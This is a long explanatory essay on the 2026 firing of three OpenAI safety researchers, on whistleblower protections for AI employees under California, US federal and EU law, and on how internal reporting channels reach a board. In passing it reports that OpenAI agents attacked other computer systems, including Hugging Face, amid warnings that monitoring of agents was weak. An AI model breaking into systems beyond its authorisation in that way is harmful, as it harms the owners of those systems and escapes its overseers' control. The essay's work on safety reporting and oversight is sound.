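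After The Information published its article, OpenAI began an internal investigation to find the source. Security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was the source and wanted to read what the researchers had written to him on Signal. They found that some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three researchers to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

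The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) dates them to that day, but it may only be when they became public. OpenAI did not name the researchers at first. It said three people had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to thezvi.

The table lists what the researchers say OpenAI told them. It draws on the Journal's reporting, the researchers' posts on X, and an NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

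| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said or done wrong |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
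| Jasmine Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox. Wang says she did not share the contents of the email with anyone, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

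### The letter to the board and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a second-hand summary, TechCrunch listed the recipients as the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. CNBC described them as board members and safety committees. In either case, the researchers were writing to directors, because the SSC is a board committee.

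The fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote in an open letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They denied being the source of The Information's article and said their contacts outside the company took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the most senior executives), according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

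This is one of the few claims in the dispute that directors can check from memory. The letter refers to board members in the plural, whereas Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed a proposal with one director and one executive. Discussing a proposal with a director is also different from getting his approval to send it to an outsider, although Balesni says he had separate authorisation to speak to Greenblatt. No director is known to have publicly confirmed or denied any of this.

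The letter urged OpenAI to bring in outside evaluators as promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and maintain open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere. The researchers also wanted the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The letter did not ask for the researchers' jobs back.

OpenAI replied on X on the morning of 9 October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was. In the full statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI says it agrees with the letter about keeping models' reasoning readable, forgives mistakes made in good faith, and has never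 dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The letter was addressed to directors, but the statement's heading presented it as a note from OpenAI's research leaders. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the dismissals, either before or after they happened.

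### Responses from lawmakers and California

Campaigners objected the day the news broke. One told Common Dreams that Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe" (*'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, 2026).

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of three employees they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

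In their October letter, the lawmakers asked for a reply by 13 November, and none appears to be public. According to that letter, OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar left out that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

None of the three researchers is known to have sued. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks on other computer systems. No court has yet tested his allegations, and The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) does not mention the dismissals among them. The case could still produce evidence about how OpenAI treated internal warnings, because Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has had similar problems and that the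 suit singled it out.

One of the researchers Balesni and Korbak's fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November, but argues that the access it gave them falls short of what Altman had promised in September.

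### What the public facts leave open

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the three researchers broke its rules seriously enough to deserve dismissal, because the company has not described the further breach of trust. The researchers therefore cannot rebut it in public. Because their messages were set to disappear, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether the messages contained secrets. Korbak says the disappearing-message setting is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, so using it is weak evidence of a leak.

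OpenAI tolerated much open criticism from its staff. Korbak had once written on X that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Wang has said that 1,386 people, including herself, signed a petition for slower AI development. OpenAI is not known to have dismissed other employees for signing it, and Altman later endorsed the idea.

The company also had serious reasons to worry about protecting its secrets. On 13 October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, Reuters reported. The charge is unrelated to the three researchers, but it makes a strict investigation easier to understand.

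But all three researchers had pressed OpenAI on safety, and two had helped investigate its most embarrassing incident. The researchers say the company put nothing in writing. Korbak has said he believes it dismissed him because he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

A leak investigation might well single out safety researchers even if nobody meant to punish them, because they talk to outside safety groups more than most employees do, and some of them had been in touch with the person OpenAI suspected. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said that part of him wished what happened had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

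An independent director could learn much more than the public can by asking for the investigators' report and the policies that the company says the researchers broke. The director could also ask how many other employees had used Signal for work and what happened to them. If dozens had done so and OpenAI dismissed only these three, the company would need to show that the three had done something worse.

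### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

Researchers have studied retaliation much more thoroughly in cases of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004, including those at Enron and WorldCom. All the cases involved American companies with more than $750 million in assets.

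"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found that employees revealed about 17% of the frauds it studied, roughly as many as auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%) combined, although exposing fraud was not the employees' job.

In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee said the company had dismissed them, forced them to resign or significantly changed their duties because of what they had revealed. Some had to move to another industry or another town. Dyck and his co-authors remarked that it is more surprising that some employees speak up at all than that most stay silent.

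The 82% comes from a study of large frauds that became public, so it doesn't measure the chance that an employee who reports a problem will suffer for it. The study would leave out an employee who told her manager about a false invoice, saw him correct it and kept her job. It would also leave out someone whose company dismissed her before her complaint reached anyone else. The figure relies largely on the employees' own allegations, and it covers only those who were named, which excludes people who revealed a fraud anonymously and were therefore harder to punish.

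Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and a whistleblower can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to notice, but the gap suggests that employees respond to the rewards of reporting as well as the risks.

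An employee who warns about an AI model is in some ways worse off than one who reports fraud. Fraud is illegal, but building a model that can break into networks may not be. When a company corrects its accounts, everyone can see that the employee who reported the fraud was right. But if an AI company strengthens its safeguards after a warning and no harm follows, colleagues may conclude that the employee exaggerated.

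### Why a justified dismissal can silence colleagues

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks there is a 20% chance that the company punishes people who raise safety concerns. She estimates that a company that does this has a 30% chance of dismissing a well-known internal critic in a given year, compared with 5% at a company that doesn't, because critics sometimes break rules too. Suppose her company then dismisses a well-known internal critic.

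Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that her company punishes critics. If it does, she thinks there is a 30% chance it would dismiss a particular critic. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 5% chance it would dismiss him for a good reason. Before she hears any news, the chance that the company punishes critics and would dismiss him is 6% (0.2 × 0.3), and the chance that it doesn't but would dismiss him for a good reason is 4% (0.8 × 0.05). If she then learns that he was dismissed, she should be 60% confident that the company punishes critics (6 / 10). This is the correct conclusion from what she knows, even if he really did leak secrets.

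Now suppose she has a concern of her own, and will report it only if she thinks the risk of losing her job is below 10%. For simplicity, assume that only a company that punishes critics would dismiss her for reporting, with a 30% chance of doing so. Her colleague's dismissal raises her estimate of the risk from 6% (0.2 × 0.3) to 18% (0.6 × 0.3), so she keeps quiet when she would previously have reported.

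A general denial does little to reassure her, because a company that punished critics would also deny it. Her estimate therefore stays at 60%. Thezvi similarly thinks OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant it.

She would learn more from a step that an innocent company is much more likely to take than one that punishes critics, such as letting independent directors examine the evidence and report whether it justified the dismissal. If innocent companies would do this 80% of the time and companies that punish critics only 20% of the time, seeing it would lower her estimate of the chance that the company punishes critics to about 27% (1.2 / 4.4). The risk to her job would fall to about 8%, and she would report again.

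A company may still have good reasons to say little. A public explanation could expose private facts about the employee, invite a defamation lawsuit or reveal the secret the company was trying to protect. Those reasons are weaker when the company explains itself to a committee of directors, who already have a duty to keep its secrets.

Vague rules further discourage employees from reporting. If the company dismisses someone for using "unsanctioned channels" but does not say which channels it sanctions, a careful colleague will avoid every channel. METR's investigators needed OpenAI's staff to explain what was in the logs. After the dismissals, Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

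There is little direct evidence of how OpenAI's staff reacted to the dismissals. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to third parties, but he is a party to the dispute. Thezvi notes that people still at OpenAI have not commented on them. They may be afraid, they may think the company was right, or they may not want to discuss former colleagues in public.

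A modest drop in each person's willingness to speak can greatly reduce the chance that a board learns of a problem. In the earlier example of 40 people who know about a worrying test result, if a dismissal cut each person's chance of telling a director from 5% to 2%, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from about 87% to about 55% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

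## Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Building a model that can break into a defended network may be legal, so a company can fire an employee for warning about one, even if she is right. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the AI employees who published an open letter in June 2024 had this problem, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

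California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers from punishing an employee for telling a government agency, or someone with authority over her, about what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. It would not help the researcher in the invented example unless she could connect the model's break-ins to a broken rule.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so one of its researchers could use this law if she thought the company had misled investors about a model's dangers. The law generally does not protect researchers at privately held companies.

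### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) partly closes the gap. Its whistleblower rules, which begin at section 1107 of the Labor Code, have been in force since January 2026. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how many operations they used, so some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

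California's SB 53 gives the strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a company's safety team. The definition excludes contractors. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill.

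A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
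- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The researcher's finding does not fit this definition well. If she fears that criminals will use the model to break into networks, the definition probably excludes her concern, however much damage they could do, because people would be directing the attack. If she fears that agents will break in on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, she still needs reasonable cause to believe that one incident could reach the threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. Four successes against a copy of one network are weak evidence for that. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees who cannot estimate the harm will stay silent.

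She may have an easier route through SB 53's transparency rules. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Suppose the company's system card repeats the February finding that the model could not break into a defended network and leaves out her result from March. She could report the card as misleading without showing that a disaster was likely. The company could use the defence SB 53 allows for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

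Section 1102.5 also protects employees outside the safety team, because it covers reports of any violation of the law, including violations of SB 53. An engineer who notices a misleading system card has nearly the same protection as the researcher who ran the test.

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee authorized to investigate or correct the problem. The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The channel accepts reports made in good faith, but the rule against retaliation protects only reports made with reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but weakly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel and have no claim if the company identified and punished her.

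### What happens if a company retaliates in California

A covered employee can sue for damages and her lawyers' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers. She must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

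This second step can decide a case in which the company had more than one motive. Suppose the company says it dismissed the whistleblower for copying test logs to a personal laptop, and the court thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have dismissed anyone who did so. That would be enough for the company to win under the usual civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but it would lose here because clear and convincing evidence requires a considerably higher probability.

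A whistleblower can also ask a judge for a temporary order against the retaliation, which could let her keep her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten her colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. The company may still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

The official penalty for retaliation is small. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum at $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in roughly every ten minutes. Greenberg Traurig mentions fines of up to $1 million per violation next to its discussion of retaliation suits, but under SB 53 those fines apply to breaches of the transparency duties.

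The Institute for Law & AI also doubts that a report of a catastrophic risk would achieve much. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on the employee reports his office has reviewed, which should show whether anyone is using the law.

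In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one critic said legislators had narrowed the protection to "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". That is a fair description of the protection for reporting dangers, but not for reporting violations.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

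The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate (S. 1792) and House (H.R. 3460), would protect many more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their job or how much computing power their employer uses.

These people could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign theft of OpenAI's secrets closely fits this definition. They could also report an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

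Whistleblowers could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. They could also go to a supervisor, or to anyone working for the employer who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or act.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Department of Labor did not decide the case within 180 days, she could take it to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

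None of these protections is in force. U.S. Senate records show that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 and that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

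### The June 2026 draft

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) for comment. Section 113 contains protections similar to those in the Senate bill. The people covered, the recipients of reports and the remedies are almost the same, but the list of what whistleblowers may report differs.

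Section 113 drops security vulnerabilities as a separate category and limits an "AI violation" to breaches of federal law. It also covers disclosures that fall under the statute protecting federal civil servants, including those about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This could be better for the researcher than the Senate bill, because she would not have to show that her company had responded badly. But Congress wrote that statute for government employees, so a company would probably argue that a private researcher cannot make a disclosure under it.

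The draft would also block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. California's section 1102.5 would remain enforceable because it applies to every industry. If the transparency rules in SB 53 were blocked, however, employees would have fewer violations of state law to report. The draft contains federal transparency rules that could replace them. Whether section 1107 would remain enforceable is debatable.

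Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The part on the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger package. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A detailed summary in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers audits, incident reports and a power to suspend dangerous models, but does not mention whistleblowers, so the bill may no longer include Section 113. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate's whistleblower bill, employees could report breaches of the new duties to a regulator with legal protection.

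*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. None of these measures appears to have become law by early December. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The whistleblower bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could return under either.

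### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for frontier developers from January 2027, does not appear to contain whistleblower protections. Employees in New York can use the state's general whistleblower law instead. The Institute for Law & AI considers that law broader than California's in two respects. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including a danger to a single person, even if nobody has broken a law.

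Saxena's article counts Illinois among the states with a frontier safety law, SB 315, but does not discuss whether that law protects staff. Whether or not it does, the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025. The Act is also unusually clear about the route that matters most to directors, because it names board members among the people an employee may tell.

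### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, those fields have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Directive covers employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers non-executive directors, so a director who took a concern to a regulator could rely on it. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 leaves out relatives, although couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

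Under the Directive, a person may report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. The Directive does not cover danger as such, but the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A company that ignored a known danger in a released model could easily be in breach. The position before release is less certain, because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some countries go further than the Directive requires. Irish law, for instance, also protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger.

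Employees can report through their company's internal channel or directly to a public authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 the office opened an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets staff ask the sender follow-up questions. Reports to EU bodies qualify for the same protection as reports to national authorities.

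If the employer punishes the employee after she makes a report, she has to show only that she reported and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the report caused the harm unless the employer proves that it had other, justified grounds. She is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. However, the Directive works through national laws, so a researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European law may not protect her job in California.

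### One researcher under three sets of rules

Suppose the researcher in the invented example is an employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities. In March she concludes that the unreleased model is dangerous, and she considers telling a director, a third-party evaluator or a journalist. The table shows whether she would be protected under SB 53, the federal bill if Congress passed it, and the EU Directive if she worked at an office in the EU. It assumes that each law allows her to report this kind of concern.

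| Who tells whom | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee tells a director | Probably | Probably | Yes, through the company's reporting channel; otherwise uncertain |
| Employee tells a third-party evaluator | No | No | No, unless the evaluator runs that channel |
| Employee tells a journalist | No | No | Only under strict conditions |
| Contractor tells a director | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | Probably | As for an employee |
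| Contractor tells a third-party evaluator | No | No | As for an employee |
| Contractor tells a journalist | No | No | As for an employee |

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists directors among the people a whistleblower may tell. In California, she would argue that a director is "a person with authority over" her. That argument is reasonable because the board supervises the whole company, but a single director cannot normally give her instructions. Under the federal bill, she would have to show that the director works for her employer and that she reasonably believed he could investigate or act. A court could rule either way on whether an independent director works for the company, since he is paid to oversee it but is not on its staff.

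Legal protection would be harder to argue for when an employee reports to some of the people best placed to help. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, are only observers on the board of the business, and Anthropic's trustees are even further removed. A cautious employee could send the same message to both a director and a manager who can act on it, although the manager might be the person she is worried about.

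The federal bill may also protect a second warning better than a first. When the researcher first tells a director in March, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it is hard to say that it has failed to respond appropriately. She could argue that it should already have stopped her colleagues from using the model. If nothing changes and she writes again in April, her position is much stronger. A first warning would still qualify if it also revealed a breach of federal law or a security vulnerability.

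A third-party evaluator such as METR is neither an employee's employer nor a public authority, so none of the three sets of rules normally covers what she tells it. If talking to METR is part of her job, she may not think of it as whistleblowing until the company objects, as Tomek Korbak says OpenAI did before it dismissed him in the autumn of 2026. Disclosures to a government evaluator might be covered. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, is part of the Commerce Department, so it is plausibly a "federal authority" under SB 53. It is less clearly a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under the federal bill, because it mostly writes voluntary standards.

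Only the EU rules offer the whistleblower any protection for going to a journalist. They protect her if she has already reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. If she contacts the AI Office in mid-March, the three months will end in mid-June, after the planned release in May. To be protected if she goes public sooner, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the breach posed an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authority was unlikely to deal with it, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

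The contractor's legal protection depends on where she works. In California she has none under SB 53 or section 1102.5, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is an employee. The federal bill treats an independent contractor like an employee. But if a staffing agency employs her and sends her to the AI company, the agency is her employer, and the AI company's directors do not work for the agency. The EU Directive covers her in both situations.

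### Gaps in the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps AI company insiders raise concerns, supports the federal bill but wants Congress to strengthen it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compare the bill with what they consider best practice and propose amendments. They approve of its "reasonable belief" standard, its protection for internal reports and its rules on the burden of proof.

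Their main objection to the bill's wording is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They say that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition, that courts would need years to settle its meaning, and that an employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. They would delete it and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. They also say that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the poor response. This may overstate the difficulty, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes there was a violation. Deleting the phrase would still solve the problem with first warnings.

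The bill also leaves out many outside testers of AI models. METR, for example, may have an agreement with an AI company but no paid contract. If a METR researcher told a regulator that the company had hidden a bad result, the bill would stop METR from dismissing her, but it would probably not stop the company from ending METR's access. Gitau and colleagues want to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a warning. Two senators complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law that year.

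Another gap is that the bill promises double back pay but does not say whether this includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who lost $2 million in unvested shares, also earned a salary of $300,000 and takes two years to win her case. If back pay means salary alone, she receives $1.2 million, less than half of the $2.6 million she lost. If it includes the shares, she receives $5.2 million. Lawyers could not tell her in advance which to expect, although a court might award the value of the shares as ordinary damages.

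Several of the other proposals would bring the bill closer to rules that already exist elsewhere:

- **State law.** An employee could report breaches of state AI laws as well as federal ones, which would bring SB 53's transparency rules within federal protection.
- **Temporary orders.** A court could protect an employee's position before the end of the case, as in California.
- **Timing.** If a company punished someone within 90 days of her report, the court would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. California already has a rule of this kind.
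- **Secrecy agreements.** The bill would forbid contracts that discourage reporting, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule does. At present it only makes them unenforceable against someone who has already come forward.

Gitau and colleagues also want to protect people on work visas. Their proposal would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew an employee's visa petition because of her report, and would let her stay and work in the country for up to two years while her complaint was pending. Without such a rule, she might have to leave the United States before she won her case.

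The proposed penalties are much harsher than California's. A company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or five years in serious cases. These penalties could make it harder to attract sponsors, and the authors expect few prosecutions.

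They would also protect an employee who went to the press after other routes had failed, when those routes were futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious. They acknowledge that American law has no precedent for such a rule, which makes it the proposal employers are most likely to resist.

### The employers' case for narrower protection

A report about a dangerous capability may reveal legitimate company secrets that competitors would value, such as how the company trained the model or which techniques make it work. San Francisco Public Press reports that some safety organisations, including a few funded by AI companies, urge states to be careful because too much mandatory transparency could put leading developers at a disadvantage.

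This concern is strongest for disclosures to journalists and outside groups. A director already has a duty to keep the company's secrets, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. It also requires the attorney general to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other officials. Those safeguards make a ban on reporting to the attorney general hard to defend, though a government office can still have a leak or a break-in.

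Security can be a more serious worry than competition. If the researcher's logs show exactly how the model got into the network, they could help an attacker do the same. She can reduce the risk by describing the result to a regulator without the steps, but the regulator may then be unable to judge whether she is right. Someone caught stealing a model's secrets could also claim to be a whistleblower. The federal bill addresses this only in part. It protects "lawful" acts, but a company could still dispute whether an employee was entitled to copy the files she used as evidence.

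Employers also have to deal with mistaken reports. A researcher may misread a test, or may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. Reasonable-belief standards still protect her. This protection is necessary because few people would report an uncertain danger if they could be fired for an honest mistake. California's limit on who can report a catastrophic risk may reduce mistakes. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that the staff responsible for safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports, although it criticises the limit for other reasons.

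An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could also make a report to protect herself. A warning sent the week before her dismissal would force a Californian company to justify firing her by clear and convincing evidence, and the proposed 90-day presumption would help her further. The company could still win if it had dated records of her poor performance, but it would struggle if it had never written anything down, even if its reasons were genuine.

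The harm from a mistaken report depends on who receives it. If a researcher wrongly reports a danger to a director and no one else, the director may spend an afternoon on the logs and ask someone to repeat the test. If she tells a newspaper, the company may lose customers before anyone has checked her work. The EU's rules therefore let employees report freely to their employer or a regulator, but to the public only under certain conditions. Gitau and colleagues propose much the same for the United States.

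## Reporting channels that reach the board

Legal protection for employees who report dangers internally helps directors only if the reports reach the board. Most whistleblowers do report internally first. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of the recipients of awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first raised the problem within their own organisations.

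Most large companies run a hotline or web form for complaints about fraud and harassment, and some AI companies now take safety concerns through the same systems. The people who operate these systems usually work for management. Several of them may handle a report before it reaches a director, and any of them may decide that no director needs to see it.

### The Right to Warn letter

In a June 2024 letter, "A Right to Warn", 13 current and former AI company employees objected to confidentiality agreements and called for anonymous procedures for raising concerns about risk with a company's board, regulators and outside organisations, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had previously worked there.

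Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI answered by pointing to its existing anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Both were new. The hotline had opened in April, according to OpenAI's page on its *Raising Concerns Policy*, and the board had created the committee in May. In Axios' account, OpenAI did not say whether a call to the hotline would reach the committee.

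### From the hotline to a director

Suppose the researcher in the invented example works at OpenAI and decides in March to use the official channel. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which include risks from new model capabilities, so her finding counts as an AI Safety Concern.

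She first has to get her concern on record. OpenAI advises staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions of research and launches where they can, because such questions need a lot of context. This is sensible, and most concerns probably end there. But a conversation with her manager may not be recorded in the system the Compliance team uses to track reports. If it isn't, and he does nothing, Compliance will not know she raised a concern. She can also go to Compliance directly or use OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages.

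OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can send her questions through the hotline without learning her name. But the details in her report may still identify her. If only four people knew about the test she describes, an investigator can narrow the search to those four and may find her name in the test logs. She could leave out the date and the tools she used, but then nobody could check the claim. Anonymity therefore protects reporters least when their reports are precise enough for a director to use.

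Compliance next reviews the report with "relevant subject matter experts". These may be the people who ran the February evaluation that her result contradicts, since few others would know enough to judge it. Compliance may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Otherwise it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on risky models) or the SSC. OpenAI leaves this choice to Compliance, "as appropriate".

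This review is narrower than a misconduct case, in which an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI says its process for safety concerns is "not considered a formal investigation". It is meant to find out whether the right decision makers had enough information. That helps if the executive in charge of the May release had never heard of the March test. If he had heard of it and went ahead anyway, Compliance could reasonably find that he was well informed and close the review. The directors might then never learn of a decision they would very much want to know about.

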